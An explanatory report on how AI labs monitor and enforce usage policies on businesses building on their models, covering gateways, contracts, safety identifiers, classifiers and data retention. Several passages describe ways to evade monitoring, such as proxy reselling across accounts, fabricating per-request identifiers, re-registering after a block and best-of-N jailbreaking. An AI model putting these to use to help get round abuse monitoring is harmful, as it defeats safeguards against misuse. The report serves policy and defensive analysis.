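# How AI labs can oversee the misuse policies of businesses that build on their models

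## Who stands between an AI lab and the people who use its models?

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train large AI models and sell access to them. Some buyers chat with a model on the lab's own website. Others, called application builders, are businesses that put the model into their own products, such as a customer-service bot or a tutor for schoolchildren. A wrapper application is a product whose main function comes from the lab's model, with the builder's own instructions and interface around it.

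The big labs each publish a usage policy, a list of forbidden and restricted uses, and bind their customers to it by contract. But the person who asks a model to help with a fraud is often an end user, who has an account with an application builder rather than with the lab. The builder may in turn buy its access from an intermediary, such as a cloud company or a reseller, in which case the intermediary has the contract with the lab. A lab that wants its policy to reach the end user has to work through businesses for which it may have only a billing address, or no information at all.

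A fictional company runs a homework-and-chat app with one million users. Students use it for algebra and essay outlines, and many just talk to it in the evenings. The company has never trained a model. It buys access through a gateway, a service that gives builders one connection and one bill for models from many labs.

### One request, there and back

A student types a question about the causes of the First World War into the homework app. The phone sends it to the builder's server, which attaches the system prompt, a set of standing instructions for how the model should behave in this product. The student never sees these instructions, which might be to act as a patient tutor and refuse to write whole essays. The server usually also attaches the earlier turns of the conversation, because the model doesn't retain them between requests.

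The server sends this bundle to the gateway's API (application programming interface), an address where one company's software can send requests to another's and get answers back. It also sends an API key, a secret string that shows which account to bill. The gateway checks the key, charges the builder, picks a supplier for the model the builder asked for, and passes the request on. The gateway commonly replaces the builder's key with its own, since it buys on its own account. Some gateways let a builder supply a key it got directly from the lab, so the lab at least knows which builder is asking.

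The gateway may send the request to the lab's own servers or to a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which runs the lab's model on its own machines and sells access to it. A model run this way is called cloud-hosted. One cloud company can sell the same model through two services. In June 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both on Bedrock and on a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS. The model's answer travels back through the gateway and the builder's server to the phone.

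The student's words reach the lab, but the identities of the student and the builder don't. The student's login goes only as far as the builder, and the builder's key only as far as the gateway. The lab receives the gateway's key, which all of the gateway's customers share. Even when a builder buys directly from the lab, its key identifies the business but not the individual users. At OpenAI, for example, an API key belongs to a project inside a customer's organisation. To tell the app's users apart, the lab generally needs the builder to add a safety identifier, a stable pseudonymous code for each user, and the gateway to pass it along.

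Each organisation in the chain can also add its own instructions to the model. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes an order of precedence in which the lab's instructions come first, then the builder's, then the user's. The paper says that each organisation can see only its own contribution. Builders and users indeed can't see the instructions added above them, but a lab that keeps logs can read the builder's system prompt, because it reaches the model with every request. Neumann and colleagues also tested six commercial models, placing descriptions of 50 demographic groups in either the system prompt or the user's message. The models described the groups more negatively when the information was in the system prompt. So a lab that tests its model without the homework app's instructions is not testing what the students use.

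### How builders reach models, and how few firms supply them

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) reports that Microsoft's Azure was the only large cloud selling OpenAI's models in 2023. Amazon now sells them too, as the list of models in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* shows. The same model is now available through more providers, each with its own rules about what happens to the traffic.

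A small number of companies hold most of the business relationships concerning AI models. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 large model providers, collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and similar documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and had a language model extract every business relationship it could find in them. For relationships concerning AI models, the map holds 1,204 companies, and the best-connected tenth account for 84.6% of the ties. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of all the companies' shares, is 0.036, which is what about 28 companies of equal size would produce. Google has the most ties in which one party supplies another with goods, services or access, followed by Microsoft and OpenAI. Google and Microsoft both make models and run clouds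 that sell other companies' models, so the roles of lab, intermediary and builder often overlap.

These figures count publicly documented relationships and don't directly measure revenue or traffic. Cen and colleagues think that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. But part of the concentration comes from the method, because a search that starts from 36 model providers will find most of its ties attached to those 36. The map is also least complete for companies like the one behind the homework app, because a small company rarely issues a press release when it signs up with a gateway.

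According to one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure. According to another, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. Both IBM and its client then stand between OpenAI and the people who use the client's application.

### What each party knows

For the homework app, knowledge divides up roughly like this:

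| Party | Who the end user is | What the use is for | What the traffic contains | What harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student (end user) | Knows | Knows | Own questions and the answers, without the hidden instructions | Knows some of it, and may have reason to hide it |
| Homework app (application builder) | Login, payment details, perhaps a stated age | Knows what the product is for; can infer the rest from conversations | Everything, if it keeps logs | Complaints from students, parents and schools |
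| Gateway | Knows the builder, seldom the student | What the builder declared when it signed up | All of it passes through; storage depends on settings | Little, unless someone reports it |
| Cloud platform | Knows the gateway | Little beyond what the traffic shows | Same as the gateway | Little, unless someone reports it |
| Lab | Knows the gateway or the cloud platform; a pseudonymous code at best for the student | Can infer it from the system prompt and the questions | Depends on the route and the retention terms | What shows in the traffic, plus outside reports |
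| Classmate who gets a threat that the app wrote | May know or guess the sender | Can infer it from the message | Only the message | Knows |

The classmate belongs in the table because *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) puts a "recipient" at the end of the chain, someone affected by an AI system who had no part in producing those effects. Recipients often have the best evidence of harm but are the least likely to know whom to tell, because a threatening message doesn't include the name of the app, let alone the lab.

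How much content the lab can see varies most, because it depends on contract terms. By default, OpenAI keeps logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. If it approves a customer for zero data retention, it does not store that customer's prompts and answers after responding, except for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. On Bedrock, the rules differ by lab. Under the terms documented for its European sovereign cloud, AWS keeps only classifier-flagged traffic for most OpenAI models and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, in both cases for up to 30 days.

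Storage matters because a single request can look innocent. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together. Suppose that a hundred of the homework app's users, one in ten thousand, are attempting serious misuse. Each may spread the work over a dozen conversations, which reach the lab among millions of others, all under the gateway's key. The lab needs stored traffic to go back and compare conversations, and a code for each user to tell which ones belong together. The company behind the homework app can compare and match them itself if it chooses to.

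### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for "the point beyond which an actor cannot 'see'" in a supply chain. A company generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties those deal with in turn, but it may have no way of knowing who is involved past that second step. The gateway is one step from the lab, the homework app is two, and the student is three.

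Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no one can properly assess the risk of an AI product, which is a hard problem for regulators. The assessment requires knowing both how the model was made and what people use it for, but the lab knows the first and the builder knows something of the second. Reed and colleagues reach the same conclusion three years later, and add that some risks arise only from the way the parts interact, so no party could find them by examining its own part. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that when businesses modify a model, the lab is unlikely to predict the risks of every possible modification, and that these businesses are too many and too varied for one set of rules to suit them all. The paper leaves out businesses that use a model as it is, which are probably even harder to keep track of because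 a business can write a system prompt in an afternoon.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers partly create the horizon themselves. Providers write standard contracts that reserve control to themselves and disclaim responsibility for what customers do, and in 2023 they made few if any checks on who those customers were or what they intended. Events in 2026 support the view that a lab can move the horizon when it wants to. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers' data had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model on Bedrock. With Fable 5, Anthropic made access conditional on receiving prompts and outputs, which it would keep for 30 days and which its staff could review. The terms seem to have changed since. The retention requirement remains, but Anthropic now tells customers who use its coding tool through Bedrock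 or Google Cloud that the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

Customers also influence how much a lab can see, which the argument about providers tends to leave out. Hospitals and banks often do not want an AI company to hold their records, and some have promised their own clients that no outsider will. OpenAI gives this as its reason for testing a system that automatically scans related interactions and sends its staff only a risk category and severity level, without the text. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) presents the two labs' approaches as rival offers to business customers. A lab that insists on seeing more may lose sales to one that does not.

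### Three ways a builder can fail

Misuse gets through application builders for different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The builder may have no real misuse policy. The founders of the homework app copied their terms of service from another website, and nobody decided what should happen when a student asks the app to write a threatening message to a classmate. They may also have agreed to the lab's usage policy without reading it when they accepted the gateway's terms. A lab or gateway can easily find this out by asking to see the builder's policy and asking who is in charge of it.

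A builder may also have a good policy and not enforce it. For example, an app's terms may forbid harassment and the app may have a button for reporting it, but the reports go to a mailbox that no one opens. This company's written policy looks the same as a careful company's, so an outsider needs evidence of what the company did, such as how many accounts it suspended last month or what happened to a test complaint. Weak enforcement is most dangerous where the lab itself can see the least. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies, so preventing misuse by those users depends heavily on the builder's enforcement.

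Concealment is a different problem. A customer might tell the gateway that it runs a homework app but actually sell plain model access to anyone who pays, perhaps as part of a proxy network that spreads the traffic over many accounts. Asking for its misuse policy won't expose the deception, because the customer will send a good one. The lab needs evidence that the customer does not control, such as traffic that looks nothing like homework. An honest builder can also serve a hidden reseller without knowing it, if one of its million student accounts belongs to a program that resells the answers.

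### Why export controls are a useful comparison

Governments have long had a similar problem with goods. Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a licence before shipping certain items abroad, such as weapons parts or advanced chips, and that bar some buyers and uses altogether. When a manufacturer sells to a distributor, which then sells to a trading company, the manufacturer loses sight of the goods after the first sale. If they reach a user whom the licence did not allow, that is called diversion. Officials and exporters have therefore had to work out how to check what buyers say about themselves, and whom to hold responsible when a broker lies. A lab that sells through a gateway faces much the same questions, but it has an advantage over the manufacturer because model access is a service that someone has to supply again with every request. Cobbe and colleagues note that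 this lets providers keep control long after the sale. A lab could stop serving the homework app immediately, provided it could work out which part of the gateway's traffic came from the app.

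## What do labs require of application builders?

To get access to a lab's model, a builder usually only has to accept the lab's commercial terms and usage policy. The commercial terms cover payment, liability and suspension, and they incorporate the usage policy. OpenAI's revised *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's revised *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

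Both policies ban obvious harms such as weapons development, child sexual abuse material, fraud and malware. Labs differ more on uses that are legal and common. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found 127 distinct restrictions across the policies of 30 developers, who rarely disclosed how they enforced them. The count of restrictions is now two years old, but a builder that reaches several labs' models through one gateway still has to satisfy several sets of rules.

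### One homework app, three sets of rules

The homework app could not use Google's model through the Gemini API, whatever safeguards it added. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit customers from using the API in any service that is directed at people under 18 or that they are likely to access.

Anthropic allows products for minors but asks more of the organisations that build them. Its guidelines suggest age verification, content filtering, monitoring and educational material, and say the organisation should state publicly that it complies with child-safety and privacy law. OpenAI's usage policy instead lists outcomes that builders must avoid, such as exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content or promoting unhealthy dieting to them. OpenAI also bans use for academic dishonesty, so telling the model not to write whole essays helps the homework app comply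 with the policy as well as teach.

The rules for high-stakes uses also affect the homework app. Anthropic names eleven areas, including medicine, law, credit, housing and education, in which a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it. The person affected must also be told that AI produced it. These rules don't cover help with algebra or general information about sleep or stress, but Anthropic counts assessing or treating a mental health condition as medical advice. If a student describes panic attacks, the app shouldn't tell them what disorder they have until a qualified person has reviewed that answer. A live chat app can hardly work that way, so the builder has to stop the model from giving such answers.

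| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users' conduct | Builder is responsible for all activity under its account (May 2025 agreement) | Builder is responsible for all activity under its account | Builder is responsible for its own use of outputs and for use by anyone it shares them with |
| Products for minors | Allowed, with a list of prohibited harms | Allowed, with extra safeguards | Not allowed |
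| Medical advice | Needs a licensed professional's involvement if it is tailored advice that requires a licence | Needs review by a qualified person, and disclosure that AI was used | Not allowed |
| Approval of an ordinary app before launch | No | No | Possible if the app loosens the safety settings |
| Builder's own written misuse policy | No such requirement | No such requirement | No such requirement |

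The last row matters most for overseeing builders' policies. These labs hold a builder responsible for what its users do, but they don't ask it to write down how it will prevent misuse.

Anthropic also requires consumer chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI. But the builder does not have to name Anthropic or Claude, so even the app's users may not know which lab to complain to.

### How a flow-down clause works

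A flow-down clause is a contract term that requires a customer to impose the same restrictions on its own customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include one for Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. A builder that uses it must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not remove OpenAI's indicators of AI origin, and must require its end users to do the same.

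The general terms are looser. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, since replaced, required customers not to "permit" end users to break its policies, but did not tell customers what to put in their own contracts. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms required customers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users followed the usage policy, so a builder that did so complied even if a user got around its filters. The current version, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, drops that phrase and states that customers and their users may use the service only in compliance with the policy. Anthropic can now act against a builder because of a user's violation, however hard the builder tried to prevent it.

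The restrictions weaken at each step because a contract generally binds only the parties that agreed to it. An April 2025 customer agreement from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, states that there is no direct contract between xAI and its customers' end users. Anthropic writes that its usage policy applies to the end users of products built on Claude, but it would probably struggle to sue a student who has never seen the policy for breach of contract. In practice, the policy mainly sets out when Anthropic may act against an account it can reach.

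Each company can enforce the rules only against its direct customers. Suppose the lab's contract binds the gateway, the gateway's contract binds a homework app, and the app's terms bind a student. If the student uses the app to write threats, the app should suspend the student's account. If it doesn't, the gateway has to notice and put pressure on the app, which is a paying customer. If the gateway does nothing, the lab can threaten to cut it off, but that would also affect the gateway's other customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

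Restrictions can also disappear when companies rewrite them. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content, most of which is legal in many countries. If the homework app's founders copied terms that forbid only "illegal use", they have not passed this ban on.

A lab can contract directly with a builder that uses its model through a cloud platform. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud bound the customer to Anthropic's usage policy, even though Anthropic received only usage data and none of the customer's content. Its terms for Amazon Bedrock were similar, but also provided for a notification when someone submitted harmful content. So Anthropic could have a contract with a builder but be unable to read its traffic, at least before the retention rules of 2026.

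Labs also protect themselves with indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Anthropic's customers must defend it against outside claims that arise from a user's violation of the usage policy. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement covered any outside claim related to the customer's application, even if nobody had broken the rules. Neither company's general cap on damages applies to these promises. An indemnity gives the builder a reason to be careful without requiring the lab to inspect anything, but a small startup may not have enough money to honour it.

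### Inspection and suspension

Anthropic's commercial terms contain something close to an audit right. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance with the usage policy, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic could use this clause to ask the company behind the homework app for its misuse policy and the number of accounts it suspended last month. The clause does not mention visiting the company, interviewing its staff or testing its complaints process.

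For products that serve minors, Anthropic also says it will "periodically audit organizations for compliance", but the guidelines do not explain what an audit consists of. They also leave unclear how binding the safeguards are, because the usage policy says builders "must comply" with the guidelines, while the guidelines mostly use "should". If an organisation has a high rate of violations and hasn't adopted the safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them. If it refuses, or the violations continue, Anthropic may suspend its account. A builder with few detected violations could apparently skip most of the safeguards without consequences.

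OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let customers ask once a year for the results of independent audits of OpenAI's security. Its section on customers' obligations gave OpenAI no similar right to inspect customers.

Suspension is the stronger tool, because the lab can use it quickly without going to court. Under the older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, OpenAI could suspend a customer for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, and it promised to make reasonable efforts to let the customer fix the problem first. By May 2025, OpenAI could suspend a customer for any violation. It could also ask a customer to suspend an individual end user, and could act itself if the customer did not do so promptly. OpenAI cannot delete a student's login to the homework app, but it could refuse that student's requests if the builder sends safety identifiers.

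Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is violating the usage policy. The word "any" gives it a lot of discretion. If a hundred of the homework app's million users are attempting serious misuse, Anthropic has grounds to suspend the app at any time. Every large consumer app is probably in the same position, and Anthropic evidently doesn't suspend them all, so it must apply a more lenient standard in practice. The guidelines on minors mention a "high violation rate", which may hint at that standard, but they don't give a number. Builders therefore can't tell from the terms how much misuse would get them suspended, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is more lenient with large customers than with small ones.

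### Approval before launch

OpenAI used to review applications before they launched, and it closely controlled what people could build. According to the changelog of its usage policies, it clarified in February 2021 that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not permitted, and by that November it had a list of uses that it almost always approved. On 25 October 2022, it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application. Two weeks later, and three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring them to register their applications at all. It said it would instead find violations through automated and manual monitoring.

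When a lab reviews a product before launch, it learns who the builder is and what the product is for, and it can ask for the builder's misuse policy. A reviewer would probably have noticed that the homework app's founders had copied their terms from another website. Weak enforcement is much harder to detect at this stage, because the builder has not yet had any complaints to handle. The review also relies on the builder's honesty, and the builder can rewrite the system prompt after approval.

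Monitoring shows what people do with the product, but it finds misuse only after launch, and only if the lab can see enough of the traffic. Losing pre-launch review therefore matters most for builders that access the model through gateways or have zero data retention, because the lab has less other evidence about them.

Since November 2026, OpenAI has again required prior approval for one group, businesses that let third parties directly access its models. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) also lists this change. A business does not need approval merely because its application uses a model to power its features. The gateway that supplies the homework app would need approval, but the app would not. The distinction is less clear for a wrapper application with only a chat window and a two-line system prompt. Its users have nearly direct access to the model, and the policy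 doesn't specify how much a builder must add before its product counts as an application.

Labs mostly require approval only when a customer wants something unusual. OpenAI requires it for national security and law enforcement uses. Google may review applications with less restrictive safety settings, and Anthropic has verification programmes for customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences who want adjusted safeguards. Under its service terms, OpenAI has no obligation to review even the third-party apps that run inside ChatGPT, though it may do so.

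### Licences for open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. A developer can restrict the use of such a model only through its licence.

Some of these licences contain stricter flow-down clauses than the terms for hosted models. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, requires anyone who passes the model on to include the licence's use restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models incorporates a usage policy and requires anyone who redistributes the models to provide a copy of the licence. Other developers impose no use restrictions. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people use the model for almost anything.

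Even a strict licence gives the developer little practical control. If the homework app ran Llama on its own servers, Meta would not receive the students' questions or the app's system prompt, and would not know that the app existed. If Meta heard about misuse, it could terminate the builder's licence and go to court, but it could not switch the model off, as a lab can with a model it hosts. A builder that a lab has suspended could also move to an open-weight model, although that model might be less capable.

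### Does any lab read a builder's own misuse policy?

For ordinary applications, none of the terms above commits OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to reading the builder's misuse policy or checking whether the builder follows it. A lab may still do so for some customers. When OpenAI considers granting a partner an exception to its usage policy, it looks at the partner's safeguards and compliance commitments, which could well include a misuse policy. OpenAI might make similar checks when it approves intermediaries, but the policy does not list the criteria.

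Anthropic's promised audits of products for minors are the best candidate for real verification. Neither the guidelines on minors nor Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* reports how many audits Anthropic has carried out, what its staff examined or how many builders failed. The child safety guidance makes builders responsible for protecting against abuse by their own users, but doesn't require any particular programme or supplier. It offers help both to builders that have "received a notification from Anthropic about prohibited content" and to those setting up safeguards unprompted. Anthropic contacts the first group after detecting a problem in their traffic. For a company like the one behind the homework app, that is probably also when a lab would first ask about its misuse policy.

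## What can a lab see of an application's users, and how does it act?

A lab usually finds out about misuse in a builder's app by monitoring its traffic. Software scores each request for risk, and the lab counts the high scores for each account. Its staff may read some flagged conversations before the lab warns, restricts or suspends someone. In a homework app, for example, whether the lab acts against one student or the whole app depends largely on what the builder sends with each request.

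### From a flagged request to a suspended app

Labs call the scoring software a classifier. It is often a small language model, and it estimates how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images.

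Since the release of GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted requests to the model by level of risk. If a customer's organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If these requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI doesn't publish how many high-risk requests count as "repeatedly".

Losing access would cut off all one million of the homework app's students. If the app buys through a gateway, the account belongs to the gateway, so the warning goes to the gateway. The gateway then has about a week to work out which customer caused the problem, and that customer has the rest of the week to find the users responsible. A builder that keeps no logs will struggle to find them.

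OpenAI can act more narrowly if the builder sends a safety identifier for each user. Its mildest step is to delay the answer. Normally a student sees the words appear as the model writes them, which developers call streaming. For a suspicious user, OpenAI may hold the answer back while it runs more checks. The student then gets the answer late, or gets nothing if it fails the checks. OpenAI suggests that builders add a loading spinner. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI tells users that an extra check does not by itself mean they broke the rules.

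If OpenAI has high confidence that a user violated its policies, it blocks the user's identifier completely and currently cannot unblock it.

OpenAI currently applies these identifier-level measures to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, and has separate rules for cybersecurity. It could therefore cut off an individual student who asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A student who uses the app to write threats to a classmate apparently falls under OpenAI's general enforcement, which acts against the account holder (the builder or the gateway). The builder is much better placed than OpenAI to deal with that student.

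People review at least some flagged cases before the lab punishes a user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this review for ChatGPT. Trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, because software can miss intent. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a closer look or ban the user. After a ban, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It can do this because it runs ChatGPT's accounts, but only the builder can close accounts on the homework app.

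OpenAI promises human review and warnings before it suspends an individual user of its cyber-capable models. But its guide to the permanent blocks over biology and chemistry contains no such promise, so the harsher penalty seems to come with fewer guarantees.

Anthropic and Google have published less about their procedures than OpenAI has. Anthropic bases its warnings on violation thresholds across a customer's entire API account, and does not mention a deadline like OpenAI's seven days. For the Gemini API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists contacting the builder as a possible first step, and authorised employees may read flagged content. Under a 2025 version of its rules, Google Cloud could suspend all of a customer's Google Cloud services if the customer ignored its questions. A builder that also keeps its website and database there would lose access to those as well as the model.

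### Making and forwarding the identifier

To make a safety identifier, the homework app can run a student's email address through a hash function, which turns it into a string of letters and numbers. The same address always produces the same string, but nobody can calculate the address directly from the string. The app attaches the string to every request the student makes. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests using a session ID, a temporary code for one visit, if the person hasn't logged in.

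The gateway then has to pass the identifier on, and labs use different names for its field. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the builder sets the identifier once and Vercel copies it into the field that OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic expects, even if the request goes through a cloud platform such as Azure or Bedrock. If one provider fails and Vercel switches to another, it sends the same identifier to the new one. A lab can then tell two students apart even though it doesn't know who they are and their requests arrive under the same gateway key.

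The system depends heavily on the builder's cooperation, though. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also leaves the choice to the builder. Builders have good reason to send them, because a lab that can't isolate one user may suspend everyone. But the founders of the homework app may never have heard of the feature. Builders can also use it inconsistently. OpenAI's identifiers don't carry over from one of its APIs to another, so an app that sends them with text requests but omits them from image requests leaves the image requests anonymous.

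A lab also can't check that an identifier stands for a real person. A dishonest builder could invent a new identifier for every request, so that no identifier was ever flagged twice. The lab might notice hundreds of thousands of users who each asked one question and never returned, but only if it looked for that pattern.

Even with an honest builder, a blocked student can sign up again with a different email address and get a different code. Someone who uses the app without logging in may only need to start a new session. OpenAI tells builders to keep blocked users from opening new accounts, but this is hard. OpenAI suggests linking registration to an existing login such as Gmail, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. Many students don't have a credit card, and parents may object to a homework app collecting their children's identity documents. School-issued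 logins would probably work better, because a student usually has only one.

### A hundred misusers among a million students

Suppose again that 100 of the homework app's million users are attempting serious misuse, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These rates are invented, but they would make it a good classifier.

It flags 90 of the 100 misusers and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 students, which is about 1,000 people. The share of flagged students who are really misusing the app is therefore

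90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%,

or about one in twelve. The classifier is right about 99.9% of innocent students, but innocent students outnumber misusers by almost 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces more false flags than true ones.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false flags. If they confirm 90% of the real cases and mistakenly confirm 5% of the others, they block 81 misusers and about 50 innocent students. At ten minutes per case, the review takes about 180 hours.

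| Response | Misusers stopped | Innocent students cut off | Innocent students cut off per misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged user | 90 | About 1,000 | 11 |
| Review flagged users, then block | 81 | About 50 | Less than 1 |
| Suspend the whole app | 100 | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Compared with blocking every flagged user, suspending the app stops ten more misusers but cuts off almost 999,000 more innocent students. The hundred misusers can also move to another app, so the benefit may not last. Suspension makes more sense if the builder is hiding what it does or ignoring warnings, or if a single missed user could help cause a mass-casualty attack. The threat of suspension is useful even if the lab never carries it out, because it gives the builder a reason to find the hundred misusers itself.

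More students are wrongly flagged if the 0.1% applies to requests rather than users. A student who sends 100 harmless requests a month then has almost a 10% chance of at least one false flag, which means about 95,000 flagged students. If the lab acts only after three flags in a month, that number would drop to about 150 if the errors were independent. But they aren't, because a student writing a long essay on chemical weapons in the First World War may trip the classifier every evening. Waiting for three flags also helps a misuser who needs only one answer.

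The same million students would generate about 100,000 false flags a month, so a lab can't judge an organisation by its raw number of flags.

Real safeguards can trigger much more often than 0.1% of the time. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, which could still mean tens of thousands of sessions in every million. But when they trigger, the user gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of a ban. A lab can accept many false alarms if the consequence is mild, but it needs much better evidence before it blocks someone permanently.

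### Who reads the traffic on a cloud platform?

When a builder uses a model through a cloud platform, human reviewers may work for the cloud company instead of the lab. At first, using Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock meant sharing data with Anthropic, an arrangement that AWS now labels "legacy". Under the newer arrangement, AWS staff do any human review that the lab requires, and the lab doesn't receive the content.

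With Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's other service for the same models, Anthropic handles the retained data itself, as it does for customers who buy from it directly. Which company monitors a builder's users can therefore depend on which Amazon service the builder uses.

When monitoring is divided this way, someone who works on an attack partly through an app on Bedrock and partly through an app that buys directly from Anthropic leaves part of the evidence with each company. Neither may have enough to act unless they share what they find, and the retention rules keep the most useful evidence, the text, with Amazon.

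On Google's cloud, what gets logged has also depended on the customer's contract. For ordinary abuse monitoring, Google Cloud by default does not log the prompts of customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, which larger businesses generally have. Other customers can ask for an exemption. But for models that Google designates as "Advanced AI", including other companies' models, Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction and now bases its retention rules mainly on how capable the model is.

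### The privacy objection

When Fable 5 came to Amazon Bedrock with mandatory data sharing, analysts at Securosis argued that the main reason to use Bedrock had been its guarantee that model providers could not use customers' data for their own purposes, and that Amazon had given this up. Without that guarantee, they wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

The homework app's students have even more reason to object than a bank does. A bank can negotiate its terms, while a student who confides in the app probably doesn't know that another company may keep the conversation for a month. Safety identifiers made by hashing email addresses can also reveal who a student is, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. If two apps hash the same student's address in the same way, a lab could link that student's conversations across both.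 Builders can avoid these problems by using a random code for each student or by mixing a secret key into the hash.

Anthropic replies that it can't detect some attacks without storing text. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios another example. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a security professional, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

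Anthropic has therefore required 30-day retention for its most capable models since 9 June 2026. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for instance when software flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. These safeguards limit casual snooping but don't help customers that can't let an outsider hold the data at all.

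Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and warned that it could hurt its business, particularly if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not, and within three months Anthropic had offered a compromise. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pressure from businesses. The headline overstates the change, because only eligible customers are exempt. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default for the Fable models, including Fable 5.2, released in November. AWS says the exemption on Bedrock lasts only until 31 December 2026.

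### Monitoring without keeping the text

Under zero data retention, a lab can still run a classifier while it processes a request and discard the text afterwards. It can probably also keep the classifier's result. OpenAI's description of its abuse logs lists classifier outputs separately from customers' content, and zero data retention removes the content. If OpenAI keeps the outputs, it could count how often a user triggers the classifier, but its staff could not go back and read what the user wrote.

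OpenAI has separate rules for models that are especially good at hacking, and customers need special approval to use these models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as "High" and GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. If a customer's suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for the whole organisation, or for just one user if the customer sends user identifiers. For customers with zero data retention, it also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer. This is sensible because OpenAI can't review those conversations later and has to decide immediately. But it also interrupts more legitimate work, and OpenAI acknowledges that it will sometimes flag real security research.

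OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for particular customers and models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then store the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. That is fair to honest businesses, but it also gives a customer who is misusing the model time to hide it.

Both labs have also designed systems that look for patterns across conversations without letting their own staff read them. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing shows OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of a risk, while the customer receives the full alert. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with a key that only the customer has. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which can store the records in the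 customer's cloud account. Software scans a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and sends its flags to the customer, whose employees investigate. If a thief uses the homework app's stolen API key, the requests appear to the lab to come from the app.

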